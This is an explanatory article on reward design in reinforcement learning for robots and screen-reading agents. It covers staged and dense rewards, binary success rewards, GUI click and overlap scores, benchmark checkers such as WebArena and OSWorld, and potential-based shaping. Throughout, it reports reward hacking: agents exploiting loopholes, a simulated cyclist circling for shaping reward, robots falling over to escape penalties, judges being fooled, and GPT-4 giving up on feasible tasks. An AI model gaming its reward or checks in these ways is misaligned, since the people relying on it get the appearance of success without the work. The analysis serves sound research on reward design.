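The number 5 inside tanh determines where the reward is most useful. *ManiSkill3* (2024) describes another cube-grasping reward that multiplies the distance between gripper and cube by 15 instead. At 10 cm this reward is only 0.10 instead of 0.54, so a robot far from the cube gets little guidance. It gets more guidance close up, where covering the last 2 cm raises the reward by 0.29 instead of 0.10. The same reward subtracts 2 whenever the gripper hits the table. It has no penalty for large movements, because the controller already limits how fast the arm can move. Where possible, a hard limit like this is often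 better than a penalty, because the agent can't exceed it in exchange for reward elsewhere.

Designers choose different weights for similar tasks. In ManiSkill's source code for stack_cube, where the robot puts one cube on another, the reaching reward goes up to 2, and a grasp replaces it with 4 plus a placing reward. *GS-Playground* (2026) uses a weight of 20 for closing the gripper near the cube and only 10 for success. A robot that carries the cube to the target keeps earning most of the gripper reward, so this weighting isn't necessarily a mistake. However, a robot that earns points for every step of holding an object has a reason to keep holding it unless it also earns some reward for letting go. *FOCUS* (2026) adds a bonus for holding the object in position above its destination, and another that grows as the gripper opens there.

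### Rewarding a way of moving

Walking has no final state to test for. The designer instead gives the robot a target velocity and rewards it at every step for matching it. A typical example is legged_gym, open-source training code for four-legged robots that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2021. Its default reward includes these terms:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching the target velocity | +1 |
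| Matching the target turning rate | +0.5 |
| Vertical speed, squared | −2 |
| Rolling and pitching speed, squared | −0.05 |
| Joint torques, squared and added up | −0.00001 |
| Joint accelerations, squared and added up | −0.00000025 |
| Change in the commands to the joints since the last step, squared and added up | −0.01 |

The first term is exp(−*e*²/0.25), where *e* is the error in metres per second. If the target is 1 m/s, a robot walking at that speed gets 1, a robot at half speed gets 0.37 and one standing still gets 0.02. The penalty on torque discourages effort, and the last two penalties discourage jerky movement, which can damage motors. All three penalties have tiny weights because the quantities they multiply are large. If twelve joints each produce 20 newton-metres of torque, the penalty is 0.048, about a twentieth of the reward for perfect tracking.

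If the penalties are too heavy, the robot earns more reward by standing still than by moving. It may earn even more by falling over, because a fall ends the attempt and a shorter attempt collects fewer penalties. To prevent this, legged_gym by default sets any negative total reward to zero.

Turning an object in the hand combines continuous movement with a goal. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained OpenAI's robot hand to turn a block to a target orientation. Each time it succeeded it got a new target, and this continued until it dropped the block. The reward at each step was

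$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

where *d* is the angle between the block's current orientation and its target, before and after the step. The hand also got +5 for reaching a target and −20 for dropping the block. A quarter turn is 1.57 radians, so completing one earns 1.57 + 5 = 6.57, and a drop costs about as much as three quarter turns earn. Turning the block away from the target and back earns nothing, because the losses cancel the gains.

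This reward does not describe how to hold a block, but the hand still learned several grips that people use, moved its fingers one after another to get a new hold, and used gravity to help with some turns. *WM-Craftnet* (2026) specifies much more, to get stable, human-like rotation rather than speed alone. Its reward for spinning an object stops increasing above a maximum speed. Other terms penalise drift, high torque, mechanical work and contact with parts of the hand other than the fingertips, and mildly favour natural hand postures. Each of these terms gives the designer more control over the movement but adds a weight to choose.

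### Back to success alone

Since 2025, many researchers have returned to rewarding only success. They train *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. A VLA first learns to imitate demonstrations, usually recorded by a person operating a robot, so it can already succeed sometimes when reinforcement learning begins.

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) trained a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT with a reward of 1 if the simulator reported success and 0 otherwise. The researchers used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. When all the attempts in a group succeeded or all failed, they discarded the group and sampled another. They also made the model's choice of actions more random so that it would try more varied approaches.

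On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, average success rose from 91.0% to 99.1%. This overstates the advantage over imitation, because Li and colleagues used a modified version of OpenVLA-OFT, and *dVLA-RL* (2026) lists a success rate of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT on the same tasks without this training. The gain was larger for a model that had seen only one demonstration per task. Its success rate rose from 48.9% to 96.9%, higher than the 91.0% their model reached by imitating all the demonstrations. On 12 two-armed robot tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, success rose from 38.3% to 68.8%.

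The model also found solutions that nobody had demonstrated. In a task of moving a can next to a pot, every demonstration showed the robot picking the can up, but the trained model learned to push it, which Li and colleagues call "pushcut". Since the reward depended only on where the can ended up, pushing earned as much as lifting. The staged cube reward would have discouraged this, because it gives nothing for placing an object without grasping it. That would be an improvement only if the owner minds the can being pushed along the table.

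Training on success alone still needs some successes to start from. Li and colleagues tested this on five RoboTwin tasks, varying how many demonstrations the model imitated first:

| Demonstrations per task | Success before reinforcement learning | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

On the hardest task, picking up two bottles, the model with 100 demonstrations improved only from 1.2% to 4.3%. At a 1.2% success rate, about 91% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. *RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* (2026) deals with a new robot that has no demonstrations, and uses dense simulator rewards because early successes may be too rare to learn from. Demonstrations thus provide much of the help that staged rewards used to provide in reaching the first successes. A robot trained with neither has the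 same problem as the untrained Fetch arm, which succeeds too rarely to learn.

The same problem returns once the model succeeds almost every time. At a 99.1% success rate, about 93% of groups of eight contain only successes, so the model learns nothing from them either. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify this in *PolicyTrim* as one limit of rewards that are only 0 or 1. The other is that such a reward gives a slow, hesitant success the same score as a quick one. When they ran a trained model on the same task several times, the number of steps it needed varied widely, so it could finish faster but did so only by chance.

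They therefore added a bonus for successful attempts that take fewer steps:

$$R_{\text{step}} = \frac{\max(0,\; S_{\text{base}} - S)}{S_{\text{base}}}$$

*S* is the number of steps the attempt took, and *S*_base is about 1.3 times the original model's average. On one group of LIBERO tasks, that average was 108 steps, so *S*_base is about 141. A successful attempt of 108 steps scores 1.23 and one of 60 steps scores 1.57, so the model can still learn from a group of attempts that all succeed.

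Used alone, this bonus reduced the average to 82 steps but lowered the success rate from 97.8% to 93.7%. Wang and colleagues explain that training pushed the model toward short attempts that had worked by luck and that it couldn't repeat. The reward can also favor a less reliable method. A 60-step shortcut that works 80% of the time gets an average reward of 1.26, slightly more than a 108-step method that never fails.

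Wang and colleagues added a penalty for attempts whose length is far from the average for successful attempts in their group, which discourages the model from favoring unusually short attempts. The average length then fell further, to 62 steps, and success returned to 97.5%. The complete method also teaches the robot to carry out more actions before looking again. After training in simulation and then on a few real demonstrations, a real arm completed three tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before, with success rates as high or higher. For example, it flipped a mug in 7.6 seconds instead of 14.6.

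### Measuring success on a real robot

All these rewards are easy to calculate in a simulator. The *FOCUS* code, for instance, reads the exact positions of the gripper, the object and the target in three lines, and detects contact with a simulated sensor. A real robot has to estimate these quantities from cameras and other instruments, and its estimates can be wrong.

Measuring whether a robot has succeeded can take a lot of equipment. Andrychowicz and colleagues put OpenAI's robot hand in a cage with 16 tracking cameras, which followed markers on the fingertips and, in one version, on the block it was turning. In another version, a neural network estimated the block's position and angle from three ordinary cameras. Its average errors were 9.3 mm and 5.0° on real images, compared with 3.1 mm and 2.7° on images like those it had trained on. Plappert and colleagues' simulated block task allows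 errors of 10 mm and 5.7°. A checker that applied those limits to the camera estimates would often misjudge borderline cases.

Contact is also hard to measure. The hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, but Andrychowicz and colleagues chose not to use them. The sensors measured fluid pressure, which depended on temperature, air pressure and the shape of the contact as well as on force. The simulator provided the speeds of the joints and the block, but these couldn't be measured reliably on the real hand.

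The usual solution is to calculate the reward only in simulation, because a robot needs a reward while it is learning but not afterward. OpenAI trained the policy for its robot hand entirely in simulation, at about two years of experience per hour, and then ran it on the real hand. The policy still needed the block's position, but it could work with imperfect estimates because its training had included artificial errors. *Text2Reward* (2023) describes a real arm that ran a policy trained in simulation and estimated the positions of cubes with a depth camera and an image-recognition model.

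But what a robot learns in simulation may not work as well in reality. With accurate tracking, the hand managed a median of 50 turns in a row in simulation, the most the test allowed, and 13 in reality. Its policy was trained with random variation in friction, weight and other physical properties. A policy trained without any random variation managed a median of 0 on the real hand. Li and colleagues got a similar result with their VLA. Reinforcement learning in simulation raised its average success on four tasks with real arms from 17.5% to 38.5%, but it still failed most of the time.

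For tasks such as folding laundry, it is also hard to write the success test in the first place. A program would need to know the shape of the cloth and decide whether the result counts as folded. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, left that decision to people. After each attempt on a real robot, the system received a label for success or failure, and a fixed rule turned the label into rewards:

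$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

This is close to the Fetch reward of 2018, with a large penalty *C*_fail for failure. The penalty has to be large because attempts vary in length. An attempt that succeeds after 500 steps scores about −500. If *C*_fail were only 100, dropping the shirt after 50 steps would score about −150, so the robot would score higher by failing quickly than by succeeding slowly.

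To work out which actions helped, Amin and colleagues also trained a critic, which predicts from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 300 remaining steps and then, 50 steps later, 200. The robot has made 100 steps of progress in 50, so its actions were better than expected. The system uses this comparison to mark actions as positive or negative, then trains the robot's model on both kinds, with the mark as part of its input. When the robot works, the system always sets the mark to positive to prompt the model for the better kind of action.

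The robot learned to fold various kinds of clothing, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. It completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the version trained on demonstrations when making espresso and folding varied clothing, and it failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding varied clothing. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

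People also took control during some attempts to correct mistakes, so the improvement wasn't all due to the reward. But on T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of training without any corrections raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. In another test without corrections, a T-shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centred and facing up. The robot started from a position in which it had often got this wrong, and after two rounds of 600 attempts it succeeded 97% of the time, without anyone having to write a program to find the collar.

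Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs people to label the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. At the time limit of 200 seconds per shirt, a round of 600 attempts could take 33 hours of robot time, and a person has to judge each one at the end. A learned reward model could take over some of this work if its judgements were reliable enough.

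## How are agents that read screens and images rewarded?

A computer keeps an exact record of its files and of what is on its screen, so checking a screen agent's work doesn't require the tracking cameras or human inspection that robot tasks can need. Defining success is harder. Each request, such as tidying a spreadsheet or posting a question, is a new task with its own criteria for success, and a program has to turn those criteria into a numerical reward.

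Designers can reward agents that read screens and images for single actions or for whole tasks. To score a single action, such as a click, they compare it with the action somebody has labelled as correct for that screen, which requires only a stored screenshot and its label. To score a whole task, they let the agent work through it on live software and examine the result. Hu and colleagues put the time for one live step at 0.5 to 2 seconds, so an attempt of 50 to 200 steps takes between 25 seconds and nearly seven minutes.

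### Scoring one action

Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *UI-R1*, trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to act on phone screens. The model sees a screenshot and an instruction, such as to click the menu icon in the top left corner. It has to choose one of five actions (click, scroll, go back, open an app or enter text) and, for a click, give the coordinates. The reward is a sum of three scores:

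$$R = R_{\text{type}} + R_{\text{click}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The first is 1 for the right type of action, and the second is 1 if the click falls inside the labelled box around the target. The third is a format reward like ViGaL's, for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, but it is worth 1 instead of 0.1. Suppose the menu icon fills a box from (10, 10) to (50, 50):

| Answer, correctly laid out | Type | Click | Format | Reward |
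|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click at (30, 30) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Click at (51, 30) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Scroll | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

UI-R1's answers have no place for the text that the agent wants to enter, so the reward can't check it. *GUI-R1* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent broader instructions, so the agent has to work out the next step itself, and adds a check on the text. The text score is 1 if the F1 score between the agent's text and the expected text is above 0.5. This threshold is lenient. If the F1 score counts shared words, as it usually does for text, "weather in London" passes with 0.67 when the right answer is "weather in Paris".

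These rewards became popular partly because they seemed to need very little data. GUI-R1 trained on 3,000 examples, while OS-Atlas, an earlier agent that learned by imitating labelled actions, used 13 million. ScreenSpot tests whether a model can find a described item in a screenshot. On its web and desktop parts, GUI-R1's 3-billion-parameter model averaged about 80%, roughly the same as the 7-billion-parameter OS-Atlas.

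The comparison favors the newer method in two ways. Luo and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL, a more recent model that could already find many items on a screen. They also picked their 3,000 examples from a pool of about 14 million labelled ones. They had a model answer each example ten times and discarded those it always got right or always got wrong, because a group of answers that all receive the same reward gives no training signal. The method therefore trained on fewer examples but still needed a large labelled pool to choose them from.

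In a fairer test, Luo and colleagues trained the same model on the same 3,000 examples by imitation. It scored 63.6% on ScreenSpot, against 80.1% with the rule-based reward. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screens from professional software, it scored 13.8%, against 25.2%. The amounts of training were still unequal, because the imitation-trained model went through the data once, to avoid overfitting, while the reward-trained model went through it nine times.

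Lu and colleagues raised ScreenSpot accuracy from 65.0% to 83.3% using only 136 examples. Their click examples came from the phone part of ScreenSpot, so the web and desktop parts are a better test. Accuracy improved there too, for example from 43.2% to 73.3% on web icons.

The format score also rewards the model for writing out its reasoning before it answers. Lu and colleagues introduced it because agents that reasoned first did about 6% better in a simple experiment. They later trained a version that answers directly, which reached 89.2%, and concluded that finding an item on a screen doesn't require reasoning. But that version was trained on about 2,000 examples with a different schedule, so removing the reasoning may not explain the whole gain.

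### A click one pixel outside the button

In the table above, a click at (51, 30) misses the icon by one pixel and scores 2, the same as a click on the opposite side of the screen. If all eight clicks in a GRPO group miss, the reward therefore provides no training signal, however close one of them came.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a bell-shaped score that is highest at the centre of the button and falls off smoothly in every direction:

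$$R_{\text{point}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{d_x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{d_y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma_x = \alpha \times \text{width}, \quad \sigma_y = \alpha \times \text{height}$$

Here *d*ₓ and *d*ᵧ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre in pixels. The width parameter α sets how quickly the score falls, and Tang and colleagues used 0.5. Because σ grows with the button's size, a ten-pixel miss lowers the score more on a small icon than on a large panel.

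For a button 40 pixels wide and 20 high, α = 0.5 gives σₓ = 20 and σᵧ = 10. A click one pixel beyond the right edge, level with the centre, is 21 pixels from the centre, so it scores exp(−½ × (21/20)²) = 0.58. A click one pixel inside that edge scores 0.64. The yes-or-no test gives these two clicks 0 and 1 respectively.

GUI-G² actually predicts a box around the button, and the click goes to the middle of that box. A second score, for *coverage*, draws a bell over the predicted box and another over the true one, and measures how far they overlap. If the predicted box has the right size, the formula is the same as the one above with ⅛ in place of ½, so the score falls off half as fast with distance. Adding the two scores gives these totals:

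| Click, level with the centre | Yes or no | Point | Coverage | Point + coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the centre | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 pixel inside the right edge | 1 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| 1 pixel outside the right edge | 0 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1.45 |
| 60 pixels from the centre | 0 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 200 pixels from the centre | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Clicks well off target get most of their reward from the coverage score. For a button this small, even that score drops almost to zero within 200 pixels.

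Tang and colleagues trained the same model with each kind of reward. On ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot, the model scored 93.3% with the bell-shaped reward and 87.4% with the yes-or-no reward. Its listed score before training was 88.8%, so the yes-or-no reward does not seem to have helped. When they used the bell shape only for clicks inside the button and gave every miss 0, accuracy was 88.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding near misses more than distant ones, not from rewarding well-centred hits.

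GUI-G²'s advantage over other graded rewards is less certain. SE-GUI, which scores a click by its distance from the centre, reached 90.3% on ScreenSpot-v2. On the harder ScreenSpot-Pro, the two scored almost the same, with 47.5% for GUI-G² and 47.3% for SE-GUI. They were also trained on different data.

The bell-shaped reward can score a working click below a miss, because it measures closeness to the centre and the user only needs the click to work. A click just inside the corner of the example button works but gets a point score of only 0.42, while the miss beside the right edge gets 0.58. This does little harm, since any policy that raises its score moves its clicks towards the centre, where every click works.

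A menu is a harder case. Suppose two entries, each 20 pixels high, sit directly above one another and the agent can't tell which one the user means. Clicking the centre of one gives an expected point score of (1 + 0.14)/2 = 0.57, while clicking the line between them gives 0.61 whichever entry is right. This rewards the agent for aiming between the entries, and the coverage score adds to the incentive. The yes-or-no test doesn't create this incentive.

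A graded reward also helps little when the agent assigns high confidence to the wrong button and never tries the right one. Hu and colleagues describe a remedy in another system, InfiGUI-G1, which makes the agent propose several places to click in each answer. It divides the accuracy score by the number of proposals, so the agent can't score well by listing every button on the screen.

### Overlap between boxes

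In *object detection*, a model has to draw a box around every object of some kind in a picture, for example every dog in a photograph. A click only has to land somewhere inside its target, but here the position and size of the whole box matter. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area that they cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

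If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right, they share 7,500 square pixels and together cover 12,500, so the IoU is 0.6. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT*, used this as a reward. The model outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and a program matches them to the true boxes. Any match with an IoU below a threshold counts as 0. The reward has three parts:

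$$R = R_{\text{IoU}} + R_{\text{conf}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The first reward is the average IoU of the boxes in the model's list. The second encourages the model to state high confidence only in boxes that match an object. Such a box scores its stated confidence *c*, and a box that matches nothing scores 1 − *c*. The third is again for layout.

Both averages include only the boxes the model lists, so the formula does not penalize missed objects. Suppose a photograph shows five dogs. A model that finds all five, each with an IoU of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.9, scores 0.7 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.6. A model that reports only the clearest dog, with an IoU of 0.9 and a confidence of 1, scores 0.9 + 1 + 1 = 2.9.

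Liu and colleagues evaluated the model by average precision, which counts missed objects, so a habit of leaving objects out would have lowered its score. In *Visual-RFT++*, an extended version with the same detection reward, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that four examples per category raised average precision by 21 points on COCO, a standard set of photographs. The model evidently didn't get its reward mainly by leaving objects out. The extended version also applies rule-based rewards to models that search the web or write code to crop and rotate images.

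An overlap reward suits screen tasks less well. Lu and colleagues rejected it for UI-R1 because the agent needs to click the button successfully, not outline it. When Tang and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for an IoU above 0.5, it scored 85.8%, slightly below the model trained with the yes-or-no click test.

### Should a partly correct action earn anything?

UI-R1, GUI-R1 and most similar agents add up separate scores for the type of action and for its details. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BTL-UI*, argue that this splits one action into two unrelated pieces, invites reward hacking and keeps the agent from understanding what its actions do. Their reward is 1 if the type and all the details are right, and 0 otherwise.

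An example shows how the objection could be correct. Suppose the agent sees a screen where the right action is a click with probability 0.6 and a scroll with probability 0.4. The click target is tiny, so the agent hits it only half the time. A scroll has no details to get wrong, so it earns both points whenever it is the right action.

| Choice | Chance that the action is fully right | Expected reward, separate scores | Expected reward, all or nothing |
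|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Scroll | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 |

Some rewards score the kind of action separately from whether it works. The agent then learns to click, although scrolling is more likely to be right, because it gets a point for choosing the right kind of action even when the click achieves nothing.

The argument for separate scores is that an agent rarely gets everything right early in training. If it gets the whole action right 5% of the time, all the attempts fail in about two-thirds of groups of eight, and under the strict rule the agent learns nothing from those groups. If it picks the right type of action half the time, separate scores give it something to learn from in nearly every group. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the distortion needn't be serious. They trained with separate scores but counted a step as successful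 only if the action and its details were both right. By that measure, their 3-billion-parameter model rose from 55.7% to 80.9% on tasks with step-by-step instructions.

In BTL-UI, Zhang and colleagues add two rewards to the one for the action, each worth up to 1. One is for layout, and the other, the "blink" reward, is for first marking the regions of the screen that matter for the instruction. An agent can therefore earn 2 points out of 3 with an action that is completely wrong.

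The blink reward may also have a loophole. An agent gets the full point for marking no regions if the screen has no relevant ones, or if the action doesn't touch any item on the screen. If "the action" means the one the agent chose, as the notation suggests, an agent can mark nothing, scroll and still get the point when it should have clicked.

### Checking a whole task

Scoring single actions can also deny reward for a valid action, because the label records only one way of doing the task. An agent that opens a settings page through the search box gets no reward if the label points to the menu. A rule that checks the result accepts either route.

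*WebArena* (2023) introduced 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and the programming site GitLab. It is a benchmark, but its checkers return the 0 or 1 that reinforcement learning needs. They come in several kinds:

| Check | Example task | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is "Samantha Jones" |
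| Contains | Find the name and email address that go with a phone number | The answer contains "Sean Miller" and his address |
| Same meaning | Compare the walking and driving times between two places | A language model agrees that the answer gives 2h58min and 21min |
| Page address | Show the merge requests assigned to me | The agent ends on the page that lists them |
| Page content | Post a question about needing a car in NYC | The new post has the right forum and wording |

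The checker for the last task works as follows:

1. It finds the address of the newest post.
2. It tests whether that address contains "/f/nyc", the forum for New York.
3. It opens the post and extracts the text of its main section.
4. It tests whether the text contains "a car in NYC".

The task counts as done if both tests succeed. The posts "Do I need a car in NYC?" and "I just sold a car in NYC" both pass, while "Do I need a car in New York?" fails, although a person would accept it. WebArena uses a language model to compare meanings when the wording of an answer can vary a lot, so not all of its checks are strictly rules.

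One way to avoid guessing at phrases is to have the agent report its answer in fixed fields. In WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, the agent reports the kind of action it took, whether it succeeded and any results. In the example in ServiceNow's *evaluation results* documentation, the checker compares these fields with the expected ones.

*OSWorld* (2024) extended this kind of checking to a whole desktop, with 369 tasks on a virtual machine running the Ubuntu operating system. Each checker has a *getter*, which fetches the relevant evidence from the machine, and an *evaluator*, which tests whether that evidence meets the goal. For a spreadsheet task, the getter fetches the saved file and the evaluator compares it with a correct version or inspects a particular property. For a request to remove Amazon's tracking data, the getter fetches the browser's cookies and the evaluator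 (`is_cookie_deleted` in OSWorld's documentation) tests whether Amazon's are gone. A check on Amazon's cookies alone would also pass an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser.

Some programs don't readily expose the information a checker needs. The OSWorld team wrote an extension for the code editor VS Code to report its internal settings, and decrypted the account data stored by the email program Thunderbird. The team needed 134 evaluation functions, and writing and testing the checker for one task took about two hours on average. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) instructs a language model to write checkers that cover every condition the user requested and return a score from 0 to 1. Another model constructs a correct result and several nearly correct ones to test whether the checker can distinguish them.

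Epoch AI, a research organisation, says OSWorld doesn't evaluate intermediate steps, so an agent isn't penalised for reaching the right state in an unintended way. Epoch AI also says a July 2025 release revised most of the benchmark's instructions and checkers, so scores from before and after the release are hard to compare.

The surrounding software can also affect what the reward covers. After the agent stops, the test program in *OpenComputer* (2026) tries to save the open file when saving matters. This keeps a correct edit from failing because the agent didn't save it, but an agent trained this way has little reason to learn to save its work.

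OSWorld also includes 30 impossible tasks, for example because the application lacks a feature the user wants. The agent earns the reward on these by declaring the task infeasible. An agent that immediately gave up on every task would score 8%, while the systems in the original 2024 tests scored between 1% and 12%. WebArena has impossible tasks too. When the instructions told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that could be done. This behavior came from the instructions rather than from training, but a reward for giving up correctly could teach the same habit if impossible tasks were too common.

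### Partial credit for long tasks

The original OSWorld checkers could give a score between 0 and 1 for partial success, though *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes them as pass or fail. The newer benchmark makes partial credit central to its scoring because its 108 tasks are much longer, taking a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints, and the checking program tests them all on the final state, in no fixed order, so that agents can take different routes.

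In the June 2026 tests, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. An expense claim with the right amount and receipts is worth little to the user if the agent never submits it. But with a pass-or-fail training reward, that attempt would earn the same as one in which the agent never opened the form.

*Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) uses both partial scores and a strict test of success. Most of its checkers start with a few *gates*, such as whether the output files exist and whether the agent has left the source files intact. The checker then scores each part of the task and returns an average weighted by importance. This average can guide improvement, but a task counts as solved only if every part is right.

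More checkpoints also create more chances for scoring mistakes. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a checker that looks only at the places along the way would also accept a driving route. Its developers looked for such loopholes by reading the checks, having coding agents attack them and studying real attempts. They also looked for correct answers that lost points because of harmless formatting differences.

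### Where rules give way to judges

Hu and colleagues arrange the rewards for screen agents in a pyramid, with rules at the base, learned rewards in the middle and language-model judges at the top. They say leading systems increasingly rely on evidence a program can check, such as a changed URL or a confirmed database entry.

They recommend other signals where a task is too ambiguous for a fixed rule, and warn that checkable evidence is incomplete when success depends on a user's preferences or on safety. They also consider it impractical to keep writing rules as the software becomes more complex. OSWorld 2.0 similarly uses programs wherever it can, and uses a model to judge matters such as whether an email suits its context, by answering yes-or-no questions. These judgments make up 11.5% of the total score, and never more than half the score for one task.

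A judge that reads only a record of the attempt can be wrong or manipulated, so Hu and colleagues describe several ways to make judges more reliable. ProRe lets the judge check the live software, for instance by opening a page to see whether a change took effect. ZeroGUI collects several verdicts on the same screenshots and accepts a success only if they are unanimous. WebRL trains its reward model on attempts by the current agent, because a judge trained only on earlier behaviour may not detect the agent's new ways of fooling it.

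## When do extra rewards for progress change the goal?

In the 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle by turning the handlebars and leaning. When they taught it to balance, the only reward signal was a penalty for falling over, and the agent learned after about 500 falls (Randløv, 1998, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?").

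In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it earned reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away.

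### Rewarding the change in a potential

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which estimates how good it is to be there. For a robot arm, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the negative of the distance to the object. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it gets the ordinary reward plus

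$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is *potential-based shaping*. Suppose a cyclist can ride from A to B to C and back to A, and C is the closest of the three to the goal. The potentials are 0, 1 and 2, and there is no discounting, so γ = 1:

| Move | Potential-based reward | +1 for each approach |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 − 0 = +1 | +1 |
| B to C | 2 − 1 = +1 | +1 |
| C to A | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
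| Whole lap | 0 | +2 |

The rule in the last column gives 2 points for every extra lap, so the agent scores highest by putting off reaching the goal for as long as it can. A lap earns no points under the potential-based rule.

The same cancellation happens on any path, with or without discounting. Over three steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

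Each potential in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and both times with the same power of γ. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the result for an attempt of *N* steps, where *G* is the return without shaping:

$$G_{\text{shaped}} = G + \gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The last term depends only on where the agent starts, so the agent's actions cannot change it. The term before it shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. In that case, shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, Φ(*s*₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. As Klassen notes, a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. Both results hold even if the potential is a terrible estimate.

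The factor γ in the formula is easy to leave out. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which describes a learned model of a robot's progress through a task, calls the plain increase in progress, Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), a straightforward choice of reward, but uses a discounted form to keep the best policy the same. In the cyclist's loop with γ = 0.9, the plain increases are still +1, +1 and −2, but the loss comes last and is discounted most, so a lap earns 1 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.28. The potential-based rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and −2, so a lap earns 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0. Plain increases equal potential-based shaping plus an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(*s′*) at every step, which gives the agent a small reason to stay where the potential is high.

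Many dense rewards for robots are further from the safe form because they reward the robot at every step for being close to the target rather than for getting closer.

### Is any other form of shaping safe?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an extra reward doesn't have the potential-based form, there is some environment and some ordinary reward for which adding it makes a worse policy score best. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state that this result depends on being free to choose the environment's behaviour. A designer who works with one known environment can sometimes add other rewards without changing the best policy. Suppose a task ends after a single move and the right move is worth 10 points more than the wrong one. Adding 1 point for the wrong move is not potential-based shaping, but the right move is still worth 9 points more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022)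 characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

But the designer has to know that the gap is 10 points to be sure that adding 1 is safe, and usually nobody knows the gap before training. Potential-based shaping is attractive because the designer doesn't need to know it.

### What happens when an attempt ends

In most training, each attempt ends, so the term γᴺΦ(*s_N*) doesn't vanish. Grześ gives an example with a starting potential of 0 and two possible endings. One earns an ordinary reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the agent gets a total of 110 for the good ending and 1,000 for the worthless one. The worthless ending gives the higher total for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1.

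Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, including at a time limit. The extra reward on the last step then cancels whatever potential the agent had built up, and in the example the two endings are again worth 100 and 0. A state that ends one attempt can keep its usual potential in another attempt that passes through it. Leaving out the extra reward on the last step isn't enough, since the states just before the end could have misleading potentials too.

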